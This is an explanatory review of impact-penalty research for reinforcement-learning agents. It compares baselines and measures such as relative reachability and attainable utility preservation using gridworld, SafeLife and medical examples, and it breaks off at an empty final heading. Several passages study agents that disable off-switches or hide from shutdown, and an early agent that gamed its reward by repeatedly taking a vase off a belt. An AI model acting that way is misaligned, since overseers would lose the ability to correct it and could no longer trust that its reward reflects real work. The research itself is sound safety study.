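Krakovna identified a conflict in how a stepwise baseline handles delayed effects. The agent has to be penalized for a delayed effect when it acts, because the effect will later be part of the default. Nothing it does afterwards can lower that penalty, so the agent has no incentive to put the vase back on the belt, and the robot has no incentive to close the door. If undoing the effect reduced the penalty, the robot would close the door, but the agent would also put the vase back on the belt.

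In both cases, the agent makes a change that will later affect a vase, and then has the chance to reverse it. Comparing states alone cannot distinguish the two cases, which differ in the purpose of the task. Putting the vase back defeats that purpose, while closing the door prevents damage that the errand would otherwise cause.

Krakovna came to think that the reward in the belt example was badly designed. She said on AXRP that in her first version, the agent took the vase off the belt, put it back and took it off again, collecting the reward each time. She stopped this by arranging the belt so that the agent could never reach a vase it had put back. She prefers to keep the inaction baseline and reward every state in which the task remains done.

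Lindner and colleagues have three objections to that solution:

- A reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its task might also be large enough to make it pursue the completed state regardless of that state's own side effects.
- Many tasks have no final state to reward. A robot that keeps a factory running earns its reward a little at a time.
- An agent that goes on earning points after finishing its task has a reason to avoid being switched off.

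They suggest drawing the distinction with a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Any state that follows from the goal counts as a consequence of the task. The agent should leave those states alone but may undo anything else. In the belt example, an arrow runs from the goal, "vase off the belt", to "vase intact", so the agent should not put the vase back. In the errand, the open door comes before the goal of reaching the store and is not one of its effects, so the robot may close it.

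The graph would sort these two cases correctly, but somebody has to supply it, and Lindner and colleagues leave open how to extend the method to tasks without a goal state. The method also protects some effects that people want the agent to undo. In an example discussed on AXRP, an agent sets up a nuclear power plant that causes pollution, and people want the agent to clean it up. If the goal is a working plant, the pollution is an effect of the goal, just as a longer life is an effect of a cure for cancer. The graph's arrows do not show that people want the longer life but not the pollution. Krakovna thought such cases might require information about human preferences, and said she did not have a good answer.

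A compromise is to use each inaction baseline for a limited time. If the robot starts a new baseline for every errand, it closes the door before the errand ends but does not try to reverse last month's work, which people may now rely on. The length of the period then determines which damage the robot has a reason to repair. This compromise does not solve the problem of the vase on the belt, because the agent can take the vase off and put it back within a few seconds, before the baseline resets.

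The stepwise baseline is still used despite the door example. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts it because it avoids penalising one action many times and always gives inaction a penalty of zero. Both reasons are sound, but neither concerns whether an agent will clean up after itself. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) uses a similar comparison to decide which of an AI agent's actions an insurer should price. An action such as a payment or a database write counts if it would put some listed external system in a different next state than a no-op would, and the agent could not freely and instantly reverse the change. Because the definition is based only on the next state, it would leave out an action whose first external effect came later.

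### Giving up moves the agent would never make

All three baselines can also lead an agent to act against its own later choices. Stuart Armstrong calls an agent inconsistent over time if it would give up some reward now to restrict what it can do later. Other parties could exploit such an agent by charging it for restrictions that bring it no real benefit.

*Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline* (2020) uses the example of a robot on a grid that earns a reward for reaching a blue button. Its penalty is a form of attainable utility preservation, which measures changes in how well the agent could pursue other goals. The only other goal in the example is to reach a red button. The robot earns no reward for reaching the red button, but it receives a penalty whenever it moves closer to or further from it.

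The robot starts seven steps from the red button. Its direct route to the blue button takes eight steps and passes within three steps of the red one before moving away. Suppose that being n steps from the red button has a value of 0.8ⁿ. With the stepwise baseline, the penalty for each move is the absolute difference between the value after the move and the value after standing still. These penalties add up to 0.8³ − 0.8⁷, or about 0.30, as the robot approaches the red button, and to the same amount as it moves away, so the total penalty for the trip is about 0.60.

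Now suppose the robot can first disable its own ability to move south for the next 20 turns, and the red button can only be reached from the north. However close the robot gets, it can't press the button until the 20 turns are over. Disabling the move lowers the value of the red button from 0.8⁷ to 0.8²¹, which adds a penalty of about 0.20. The robot can then walk past the red button without further penalty, because each step leaves the waiting time unchanged. It reaches the blue button by the same route with about 0.40 less penalty. It would therefore give up as much as 0.40, in units of the penalty, to disable a move it never planned to make.

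The other two baselines have the same weakness. The robot stands still in both, so the red button is always seven steps away. On the direct route, the robot is closer than that for seven of its eight steps, and the penalties add up to about 1.04. The penalty would disappear if the robot could ensure that it always needed at least seven turns to reach the red button.

A commenter on Armstrong's post thought this might sometimes be useful, because an agent that limits itself in this way may gain only the narrow abilities its task requires. In the example, though, the restriction lowers the measured impact without changing how the robot behaves towards the buttons.

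The inconsistency arises because the penalty depends on what the agent could do, which the agent can alter. Changing the baseline does not solve this problem. If the penalty depended only on whether a vase was broken, the robot would have no reason to disable a move, whichever baseline it used.

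## How the difference from doing nothing is measured, and test results

In the conveyor-belt examples, the penalty depended only on the vase or the sushi, which works only if the designer already knows that those objects matter. A more general approach compares what the agent could still do from the actual state with what it could do from the baseline state, regardless of what the objects are.

### States that become harder to reach

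Krakovna and colleagues define how reachable state y is from state x as

reach(x, y) = γⁿ

where n is the number of steps on the quickest route from x to y, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. If the agent can never get to y, the reachability is zero.

The simplest penalty is *unreachability*, 1 − reach(s, s′), where s is the actual state and s′ is the baseline state. It is at its maximum of 1 after any irreversible change. An agent that has broken one vase therefore receives no further penalty for breaking ninety-nine more, and an agent whose task requires one irreversible step has no reason to avoid others.

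*Relative reachability* takes every state into account:

d = (1/|S|) × Σ max(reach(s′, x) − reach(s, x), 0)

The sum runs over all states x, and |S| is the number of states. The result is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline. States that have become easier to reach count as zero.

Suppose a house has two rooms, a hall and a kitchen, and a robot can reach a vase in the doorway from either one. The vase is either whole or broken, so there are four possible states. At each step the robot can stay still, walk to the other room or break the vase, which it cannot mend. It starts in the hall with the vase whole. The table shows how reachable each state is after one action, with γ = 0.9.

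| State to reach | After a no-op | After walking | After breaking the vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall, vase whole | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Kitchen, vase whole | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Hall, vase broken | 0.9 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Kitchen, vase broken | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Walking makes both hall states slightly harder to reach, so its penalty is (0.1 + 0.09) / 4, or 0.0475. Breaking the vase makes two states permanently unreachable, so its penalty is (1 + 0.9) / 4, or 0.475. With γ = 1, distance no longer matters, so walking has no penalty and breaking the vase has a penalty of 0.5.

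The relative reachability penalty is higher for breaking a hundred vases than for breaking one, but not by much. With γ = 1 and many separate vases, breaking the first makes half of all states unreachable. Breaking the second removes half of the rest, which brings the total penalty to 0.75. After ten vases the penalty is 0.999, so the remaining ninety add almost nothing. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people value, which would help but would again require information about human preferences.

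They also considered *empowerment*, which measures how reliably an agent can bring about many different futures. An agent that replaced the sushi on the belt with a vase might keep the same empowerment, because it would lose some options and gain others. A penalty on lost empowerment would then be zero, while relative reachability would still count the states the agent could no longer reach.

### How well the agent could pursue other goals

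*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP) measures change in terms of goals rather than states. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) assume that designers will often get a reward function wrong and correct it later. The correction is useless if the agent has already destroyed what the corrected task requires. Nobody knows the correct reward function in advance, so the agent tries to preserve its ability to pursue a set of *auxiliary* reward functions.

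Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the total discounted reward the agent could collect under auxiliary function i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that function as well as possible. The AUP penalty is

PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op)|

and the agent's reward is

r(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

where r is the task reward and λ is the weight. SCALE is the sum of all the Qᵢ(s, no-op), or in some versions the penalty for a mild reference action. Dividing by it matters because the units of a reward function are arbitrary. If a designer multiplied every auxiliary reward by ten, PENALTY and SCALE would both grow tenfold and the agent would behave as before.

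Suppose there are two auxiliary functions in the two-room house. One gives a point for each step the robot spends in the kitchen while the vase is whole. The other gives a point for each step in the hall, whether or not the vase is broken. With γ = 0.9, a robot that earns a point at every step forever has a discounted total of 10.

| Auxiliary goal | Q after a no-op | Q after walking | Q after breaking the vase |
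|---|---|---|---|
| In the kitchen, vase whole | 8.1 | 9 | 0 |
| In the hall | 10 | 9.1 | 10 |
| **PENALTY** | | **1.8** | **8.1** |
| **PENALTY / SCALE** | | **0.10** | **0.45** |

SCALE is 8.1 + 10, or 18.1. As before, breaking the vase has a much larger penalty than walking, but only because one of the goals involves the vase. If the hall goal were the only one, the robot could break the vase without penalty, while walking to the kitchen would still have a penalty of 0.09.

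Turner and colleagues nevertheless generate the auxiliary reward functions by giving each state a random number between 0 and 1. In the two-room house, about half of all such functions give their highest number to a state where the vase is whole, so breaking the vase lowers what the robot could achieve under them. They argue more broadly that the ability to pursue one goal tends to come with the ability to pursue others. For example, spilt paint interferes with every task that needs a clean floor, and a broken machine interferes with making any of its products. Such damage probably also lowers what the robot could achieve under the correct reward function, even if that function is not in the auxiliary set.

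Relative reachability is a special case of AUP in which each state has one auxiliary function that rewards only reaching that state, and the penalty counts only losses.

### Why AUP penalises gains

The penalty applies even when an agent becomes more capable, which may seem odd. In the example, half of the penalty for walking arises because the robot can now pursue the kitchen goal more easily.

Turner and colleagues count gains as well as losses because of how an agent might respond to shutdown. Suppose an agent in a factory predicts that people will switch it off if it does nothing. Once off, it cannot pursue any goal, so hiding from them would greatly increase its attainable values compared with doing nothing. A measure that counts only losses would let it hide without penalty. AUP counts the absolute change, so hiding has a very large penalty. If people were going to leave the agent running,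 switching itself off would be penalized just as heavily, because its attainable values would fall by an equally large amount.

However, Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising gains can also discourage an agent from improving its surroundings in ways people want.

The formula also measures effects only one step ahead, which can hide the effect of avoiding shutdown. In one of Turner and colleagues' tests, the agent has two steps in which to disable an off-switch. If it takes a no-op first, it can still disable the switch on the next step, so its attainable values hardly fall. They calculate that disabling the switch has a penalty of 1 before scaling, instead of 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 at their discount factor of 0.996. Inaction rollouts solve this by comparing the agent's options several steps later, when an agent that did nothing would already be off.

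### Keeping later tasks possible

In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues gave a different justification for a similar measure. Side effects matter, they argue, because people may want the agent to do something else afterwards in the same place. A robot that has broken the vase cannot later put flowers in it. They therefore give the agent a bonus for keeping possible later tasks achievable:

bonus = β × D × Σ F(i) × γⁿ

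Task i is to reach a particular state, n is the number of steps the agent would need to get there, and F(i) is the probability of that task, which is the same for all states. β sets the importance of later tasks. D is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before then, as if the current task might be cut short at any step.

A bonus for being able to return to the starting state is the special case with only one later task, and it has the same weakness as unreachability.

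The basic bonus rewards interference, as in the sandwich example. Suppose the vase's owner is about to break it, and the robot could stop her. Without β and D, the bonus is the average of a column in the reachability table. That average is 0.9025 if the robot stops her and remains in the hall, and 0.475 if it lets her break the vase.

Adding the inaction baseline fixes this. Two imaginary agents set out for the later goal, one from the actual state and one from the baseline state. The first to arrive waits for the other, so the bonus depends on when the slower agent arrives. If they need n and n′ steps, γⁿ becomes γ^max(n, n′). A task that the baseline agent can never complete adds no bonus, so the actual agent gains nothing by keeping that task possible.

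In the baseline, the owner breaks the vase, so tasks that need a whole vase drop out of the sum. Letting her break it still gives the robot a bonus of 0.475, while stopping her now gives only 0.4275. If nobody else is going to touch the vase, the bonus is 0.9025 for doing nothing, 0.855 for walking and 0.4275 for breaking the vase. Compared with doing nothing, walking loses 0.0475 and breaking the vase loses 0.475, the same as the relative reachability penalties calculated above. Krakovna and colleagues show that the two methods always create the same incentives when there are no chance events.

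### Tests in gridworlds

A *gridworld* is a simulated floor of a few dozen squares on which the agent moves one square at a time. Researchers use gridworlds because each one can isolate a single kind of mistake.

Krakovna and colleagues tested three measures (unreachability, relative reachability and attainable utility) with each of the three baselines. They ran the tests in a sushi restaurant, a room with a vase on a belt, and a room where a box blocks the way to the goal. In the box room, the shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where nobody can get it out, while a slightly longer route pushes it sideways. They also ran a test with an off-switch, but without the stepwise baseline. They scored the agents from 0 for the unwanted behaviour to 1 for the desired behaviour, and averaged the results over 20 runs. The table shows which measures failed.

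| Unwanted behaviour | Starting-state baseline | Inaction baseline | Stepwise inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the sushi away | Relative reachability, attainable utility | None | None |
| Putting the vase back on the belt | None | Most versions of all three | None |
| Pushing the box into the corner | Unreachability | Unreachability | Unreachability |
| Disabling the off-switch | None | Relative reachability and attainable utility, if they count only losses | Not tested |

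Taking the sushi and putting the vase back are mainly failures of the baseline. A badly designed penalty introduces these problems, since an agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in the restaurant and 0.98 with the vase. The failure with the box comes from the measure. Unreachability scored 0 with every baseline, no better than having no penalty, because it treats both ways of moving the box as equally bad when both are irreversible. Disabling the switch is also a failure of the measure, since agents stopped doing it when the measure counted gains as well as losses.

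The division has exceptions. In the restaurant, unreachability did not lead to interference even with the starting-state baseline, because the agent could not reach the starting state whatever it did. The penalty was therefore always 1 and had no effect on its choices. With the inaction baseline, the agent left the vase off the belt under versions of unreachability and relative reachability that counted only irreversible losses, because taking the vase off was reversible and there was no penalty to offset.

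For each combination, Krakovna and colleagues tried weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that scored best against a record of the designers' true preferences, which the agent could not see. The results therefore show how each penalty performs at its best weight. A designer who could not list the side effects in advance would have no such record.

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds they chose, three of which resemble the ones above. Each agent had at most 20 steps. It earned 1 point for completing its task and lost 2 for causing the side effect, but it did not observe the 2-point deduction. The main AUP agent used 30 random auxiliary functions and planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model. The other versions each changed one part of the design.

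| Agent | Box into corner | Bumping into a person | Disabling off-switch | Putting vase back | Stopping a pallet on its way to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fails | Fails | Fails | Avoids | Avoids |
| AUP | Avoids | Avoids | Avoids | Avoids | Avoids |
| AUP without a planning model | Avoids | Avoids | Fails | Avoids | Avoids |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Avoids | Avoids | Fails | Avoids | Fails |
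| AUP, inaction baseline | Avoids | Avoids | Avoids | Fails | Avoids |
| AUP, counting only losses | Avoids | Avoids | Fails | Avoids | Avoids |
| Relative reachability | Avoids | Avoids | Fails | Fails | Avoids |

The last row does not compare relative reachability and AUP fairly, because Turner and colleagues gave relative reachability the inaction baseline and counted only losses. Each of its failures also appears in an AUP agent with the same design choice. They expect relative reachability to pass all five tests if it uses the stepwise baseline and also penalizes gains. AUP is more practical because it needs only a few auxiliary functions (five random ones were enough in the box world), whereas relative reachability compares every pair of states.

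With the starting-state baseline, Krakovna and colleagues' agents left the off-switch alone, but Turner and colleagues' agent did so only when the penalty weight, λ, was above 1. This weight may explain the difference. In Turner and colleagues' worlds, an episode ends when the agent reaches its goal, after which it can collect no auxiliary reward. PENALTY then equals SCALE, so reaching the goal is worth 1 − λ. When λ is above 1, this value is negative and the agent never finishes its task. In the off-switch test, the agent should let people switch it off before it finishes, so it can pass even if its penalty is far too large.

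To test the future-task method, Krakovna and colleagues used the restaurant and the box room again, along with a vase on the shortest path to the goal. They added puzzles in which the agent collects two or three coins and may push boxes into places where they get stuck. The table gives the average number of unwanted effects per episode.

| Agent | Sushi taken | Vase broken | Box in corner | Two-coin puzzle | Three-coin puzzle |
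|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Bonus for being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Neural network version, no baseline | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Neural network version with baseline | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The baseline removed the interference without adding side effects elsewhere. The exact method, which got the perfect scores, ran out of memory on the puzzle with three boxes and three coins, so only the neural network version, which estimates the distance to each goal, could attempt it. That version still broke the vase in about one episode in eight, and in the three-coin puzzle it caused about a third as much damage as an agent with no bonus. It was also allowed to give up a tenth of its task reward.

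### A larger world that changes by itself

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test and stated that relative reachability and AUP needed further research before anyone could apply them to large, changing worlds. SafeLife builds on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die at each step depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. A small disturbance can spread into a chaotic pattern. The agent moves around this grid, creating or destroying cells to earn its reward, and can easily ruin green patterns that do not affect that reward.

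Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, applied AUP to four SafeLife tasks. SafeLife worlds have billions of states, so assigning a random reward to each was impractical. Instead, the agent moved at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into a single number, which became the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent a million steps learning how much of this reward it could collect, and 3.9 million more learning its task while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

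Side effects were scored by comparing the green cells at the end of an episode with those that would have been there without the agent. This score uses an inaction baseline, although the penalty uses the stepwise one. The main comparison agent was also trained with PPO, but without the penalty.

| Task | Side effects compared with PPO | Reward compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Building patterns | 28% | Higher |
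| Removing red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Building patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Building patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

Another comparison agent lost points for every cell that differed from its starting value. In the three tasks without random new cells, it earned less reward than AUP but kept side effects low, causing fewer than AUP in two of them. When new cells appeared at random, the agent wandered erratically and usually earned no reward, as one would expect when an agent is penalized for changes it did not cause.

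AUP also let the agent move crates and put them back with little penalty. Turner and colleagues prove a limit that explains this. If auxiliary rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent can always get from one state to another and back within k steps each way, each attainable value differs between the two states by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, this limit is 1 for a move that takes one step to reverse, while an irreversible change can alter an attainable value by up to 10.

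Some results don't fit well with the theory that AUP works by protecting many possible goals. On that theory, adding auxiliary functions should help, as it did in the gridworlds, but in SafeLife one function worked well and four or eight worked poorly. Turner and colleagues suspect that one function can substitute for many because attainable values are strongly correlated, but this doesn't explain why adding more made performance worse. They also suggest that the penalty may have helped guide the agent's learning, since AUP sometimes earned more reward than the unpenalised agent. If so, part of AUP's success may have little to do with restraint.

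The agent's behavior was again sensitive to the weight λ. With a final λ of 0.5 instead of 0.1, the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving entirely. *RLVP* (2026) reports that language-model agents became similarly inactive when trained on a penalty with no reward for completing the task.

Turner and colleagues tested most of the agents on the same eight levels they had trained on, and results varied from one set of levels to another. When every episode used a new level, the single-number version earned less reward, but a version that compressed the view into 16 numbers could still reduce side effects without losing reward. SafeLife is a game in which side effects are easy to count, but the results show that the comparison with a no-op can work without a list of states or a perfect model of the future.

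### The boy who broke the vat

Later work has combined the comparison with other motives. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) bases its test on an old Chinese story in which the boy Sima Guang breaks a large water vat to save a child who fell in. The agent moves on a seven-by-five grid, earns 1 point for reaching a goal, and loses 0.01 for each step. It can smash vats in its way. The task reward does not depend on the vats or the people trapped in them.

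The agent imagines how its actions would affect its prospects under a set of randomly generated reward functions, much as in AUP. It updates each Qᵢ from its own experience, and its penalty for side effects is

average of |min(0, Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op))|

This is the stepwise comparison with only the losses counted. A second term adds a reward for improving another person's prospects:

average of Qᵢ(s_other, a) − Qᵢ(s_other, no-op)

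Here s_other is the situation the agent would face in the other person's place. An agent that enters a vat is stuck there until the episode ends, so it learns from experience that it can achieve very little inside one. Smashing the vat would improve the trapped person's prospects on the same scale.

The researchers tested the agent in six layouts, with each term switched on or off. The table shows some of the results as the share of vats left intact or people rescued.

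| Layout | Result | Task reward only | With side-effect penalty | With empathy term | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vat on the route, nobody trapped | Vats whole | 0.038 | 0.995 | 0.007 | 0.992 |
| Vat on the route, person trapped | Rescued | 0.987 | 0.003 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Person trapped away from the route | Rescued | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Several vats, rescue needs a detour | Rescued | 0.035 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.997 |
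| Several vats, rescue needs a detour | Vats whole | 0.973 | 1.000 | 0.561 | 0.519 |

The penalty worked as intended when nobody was trapped, but when a person was in a vat on the route, it stopped almost every rescue. The agent with only a task reward had saved that person by accident, because smashing the vat was the quickest way to the goal. The empathy term restored these rescues and led the agent to rescue people even when that required a detour.

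The last row is less favourable to the combined design because, with a person present, adding the penalty to the empathy term slightly reduced the share of vats left whole. The paper suggests that sparing the other vats may also serve the trapped person's interests, so the empathy term may already protect those vats. In these experiments, the do-nothing comparison therefore mattered mainly when there was nobody to help.

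The side-effect penalty counts only losses, so it would give the agent no reason to leave an off-switch alone, as the gridworld tests of AUP showed. The six layouts could not expose this weakness. The empathy term also assumes that other people can do roughly what the agent can do. That is reasonable for a figure stuck in a vat on the same grid, but a robot in a hospital bed could do very different things from a patient in the same bed.

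*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes the related criticism that AUP and the future-task method protect the agent's own options. A person's options and the agent's often shrink together, as when a vase breaks, but a trapped child loses nearly all of their options while the agent outside loses none. The paper's method vetoes actions that would harm the person the agent cares for, instead of adding another term to the reward.

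Most tests have used simulations of this kind. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) moved to SafeLife because earlier side-effect research had mostly used worlds simple enough that an agent could store a value for every state. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapted AUP's penalty to language-model agents, partly because the original penalty requires a value function for each auxiliary goal and has no principled way to choose λ.

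## When doing nothing is itself harmful

In most of the tests described so far, an agent that took a no-op stayed on its square and did no damage. But if the agent is driving a car, a no-op means letting go of the wheel. Lindner and colleagues use this example to argue that inaction is not always a safe policy, and so not always a safe baseline.

### One turn of the wheel

Suppose an agent is driving a car towards a bend. The road after the bend is straight and level, so a car that gets round it will roll harmlessly to a stop if nobody touches the controls. The agent can steer round the bend, cut the corner and knock down a garden wall, or let go of the wheel and crash. The table uses invented numbers, and the penalty is the difference in damage from the baseline.

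| Action | Damage | Stepwise penalty, with rollouts | Inaction penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer round the bend | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Cut the corner | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Let go | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The stepwise baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. When the agent is driving a car, doing nothing leads to a crash, so careful steering gets the largest penalty because its outcome differs most from the crash. The inaction baseline compares each action with a world where the agent never acted and the car is still in the garage, so the penalties rise with the damage, as a passenger would want. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* lists the lack of a penalty for inaction as an advantage of the stepwise baseline, but this is a fault when the agent is driving.

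Counting only losses does not correct the stepwise column. No action is worse than the crash, so all three have a penalty of zero and the agent has no reason to avoid damaging the wall. The rollouts cause a further problem on a winding road. After the agent steers round one bend, the simulated agent stops steering at the next, so both rollouts end in a crash and the steering appears only to have delayed it.

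The garage is also an imperfect reference, because the passenger's arrival counts as a difference from the baseline and the agent may gain by driving them home again. The reference also depends on when the agent started. Lindner and colleagues point out that when an agent takes over from a human driver on the highway, the car is already moving in the starting state. If the agent never acts, the car crashes, and both baselines penalise careful steering.

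In that case, a better baseline is a world in which the human kept driving. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* allows for this by separately describing how the world changes when nobody deploys the agent and how it changes under each of the agent's actions, including any no-op.

### What happens by default and what ought to happen

Krakovna responds to such cases by arguing that a baseline describes what happens by default, not what ought to happen. This is a good answer when the agent is a bystander. If someone dies in a town where nobody has deployed the agent, the death is not part of the agent's impact.

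The answer is weaker when the agent is driving a car. Without the agent, the crash would not have happened, because the passengers got in expecting something to steer. The stepwise baseline treats the agent letting go of the wheel as the default.

The crash also affects the agent's score, whether or not anyone approves of it. Suppose the agent earns 20 points for getting round the bend and the penalty has a weight of 1. With the stepwise penalties in the table, letting go scores 0, careful steering scores 10 and cutting the corner scores 13. The task reward is large enough to make the agent protect the passengers, but the agent does so by cutting the corner and knocking down the wall. The penalty was supposed to prevent that kind of side effect. Raising the task reward would not help, because both ways of getting round the bend earn it.

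*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* calls an agent's performance detrimental if the designer would prefer the world in which nobody had deployed it. Preventing a crash then counts in the agent's favour, because the definition compares how good the two worlds are, not how much they differ. But the comparison uses the designer's true preferences, so it is more useful for analysing agents than as a penalty to build into one.

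### When every action looks drastic

Lindner and colleagues also argue that both inaction baselines can reward idleness in nonlinear environments, where small disturbances grow. Suppose a robot has to carry a parcel across a busy station, and its first step changes the crowd's movements by a millionth of the difference between two unrelated days. If that change doubles every minute, it will be as large as the difference between two unrelated days after 20 minutes. By then, a robot that crossed carefully and one that knocked someone over are about equally far from the baseline.

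This happens with the inaction baseline and with a stepwise baseline whose rollouts extend 20 minutes ahead. Rollouts pick up delayed effects that nobody cares about as well as delayed harm. Without them, a stepwise comparison would register only the initial millionth, but it would also miss the harm from dropping a vase from a tall building.

There may then be no safe weight, as in the earlier market takeover example. The two crossings have almost the same penalty, so if the rough one is slightly faster, the robot may choose it at any weight low enough for the robot to move at all.

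Lindner and colleagues distinguish typical actions, which many tasks require, from atypical ones. A robot can still do most of its ordinary work if a penalty stops it from firing a weapon, but almost none if the penalty stops it from walking.

A coarser description of the world may help. An agent that forecasts online sales, for example, can track total demand instead of modelling each customer. Lindner and colleagues have doubts about this, because small disturbances can grow until they alter coarse features too, such as the weather, and because an advanced agent may benefit from changing its own description to predict more accurately. They also reject making the agent a worse predictor, since it needs good predictions to avoid side effects. The measure of difference therefore has to distinguish an ordinary change in the weather from a hurricane, and this again requires judging which changes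 matter.

### Replacing the no-op with a safe policy

Designers of a self-driving car could compare each action with a safe manoeuvre instead of a no-op. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, describe a standard for such cars that could provide one. If the car meets a situation it cannot handle, it alerts the driver, who has 10 seconds to take control. If the driver does not respond, the car flashes its emergency lights, slows down and stops.

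In an example from Lindner and colleagues, a car detects a stationary vehicle that it will hit in 8 seconds. The usual safe policy of waiting 10 seconds for the driver would cause a crash. Designers need a default that is safe in every state the agent might reach, including states they have not thought of. Lindner and colleagues say that designing such a policy from expert knowledge can take a long time and is not always feasible. They consider this an open problem that has to be solved before impact penalties can be used for tasks that need continuous control.

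Whoever chooses the default can also influence the result. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* proposes pricing insurance for an agent's action by comparing the action with a "minimal-authority safe default", the action that serves the same intention while committing the agent to as little as possible in the outside world. For a payment, the default might be to prepare the transfer and leave a person to approve it. The contract fixes the default in advance so that an operator cannot see the price and then pick a default that makes its action look cheaper to insure.

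Designers could instead train a model to imitate a trusted person and penalise the agent for departing from the model. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) finds a weakness in this approach. An imitator that represents its uncertainty accurately must give some probability to actions the trusted person would never take, especially in new situations. If it gives one such action a probability of 1 in 1,000, an agent that always takes that action has a KL divergence (a common measure of the distance between policies) of only ln(1,000), or about 6.9, from the imitator, but an infinite divergence from the trusted person. Limiting the agent's divergence from the imitator therefore does not ensure that it behaves like the person.

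Another option is to use what people expected the agent to do as the baseline. Ordinary driving would then have almost no measured impact, and letting go of the wheel would have a large one. But people's expectations are often vague, and the passengers may disagree.

### Harm compared with a default action

All these baselines measure how much the world changes. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, instead measure how much worse off a person is than they would have been under a default action. If the agent takes action a in circumstances x and the outcome is y, the harm is

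h(a, x, y) = Σ P(y* under ā | a, x, y) × max(0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y))

Here ā is the default action, y* is an outcome it might have produced, and U is the person's utility. P is the probability that the default would have produced y*, given what actually happened. The maximum ensures that only losses count, and a matching formula for benefit counts only gains.

The paper's main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. The table shows outcomes for 100 patients, with no treatment as the default and a utility of 1 for survival.

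| | Survivors among the 50 who would have lived untreated | Survivors among the 50 who would have died untreated | Expected harm | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 50 | 30 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Treatment 2 | 40 | 40 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Both treatments save 80 patients, so an agent that maximises survival has no preference between them. But treatment 2 kills 10 people who would otherwise have lived. Richens and colleagues show that benefit minus harm always equals the gain in expected utility over the default, which is 0.3 for both treatments. To make an agent prefer treatment 1, they subtract λ times the harm from each treatment's utility. With λ = 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7.

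Unlike an impact penalty, a harm penalty does not discourage improvements. In another example, an AI assistant manages Alice's investment and can add $10 to her return with certainty. An agent penalized for variation in returns never adds the $10, and may shrink or cancel the investment instead. An agent penalized for harm never lowers her expected return, because losses that the market would have caused anyway do not count as harm.

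Richens and colleagues also applied the formula to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic, using a dose-response model fitted to data from randomised trials. The expected improvement over a dose of zero was greatest at 19.3 mg a day. With λ = 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. They calculated that a dose below 19.3 mg could reduce expected harm by 90% while losing only 2% of the drug's effect.

These figures depend on the model's assumptions about how the same patient would respond to different doses. *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) explains that a trial shows the range of outcomes in each group, but not how a patient in one group would have fared in the other. If 50% of untreated patients and 80% of treated patients survive, the expected harm could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. A trial comparing each treatment with no treatment would therefore give the same results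 for treatments 1 and 2. A doctor has to know something about how the treatments work to tell them apart.

### Agents that cannot reason about counterfactuals

Giving the agent an extra penalty for deaths after treatment 2 would avoid this difficulty only as long as treatment 2 is the more harmful one. An objective with this penalty is *factual*, meaning that it depends only on the action, the circumstances and the actual outcome. If the agent moves to a population in which treatment 1 causes the allergic reactions and treatment 2 is harmless, both treatments might still save 80%. The penalty would then make the agent choose treatment 1, which kills people for no additional benefit.

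Richens and colleagues prove that every factual objective has this weakness. For each one, some change in how actions lead to outcomes will make the agent choose a needlessly harmful action, even if it retrains under the new conditions. An action is needlessly harmful if another action has at least as high an expected utility and causes less expected harm. The theorem requires that outcomes matter enough to the person that, among the default action and two others, the best outcome of each is better than the worst outcome of either of the others.

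The theorem shows that such a change exists, but not that it is likely. An agent that maximises utility minus λ times harm avoids the problem under any change if it has a correct causal model of the new conditions. As the trial example shows, ordinary outcome data may not be enough to build that model.

### What the choice of default decides

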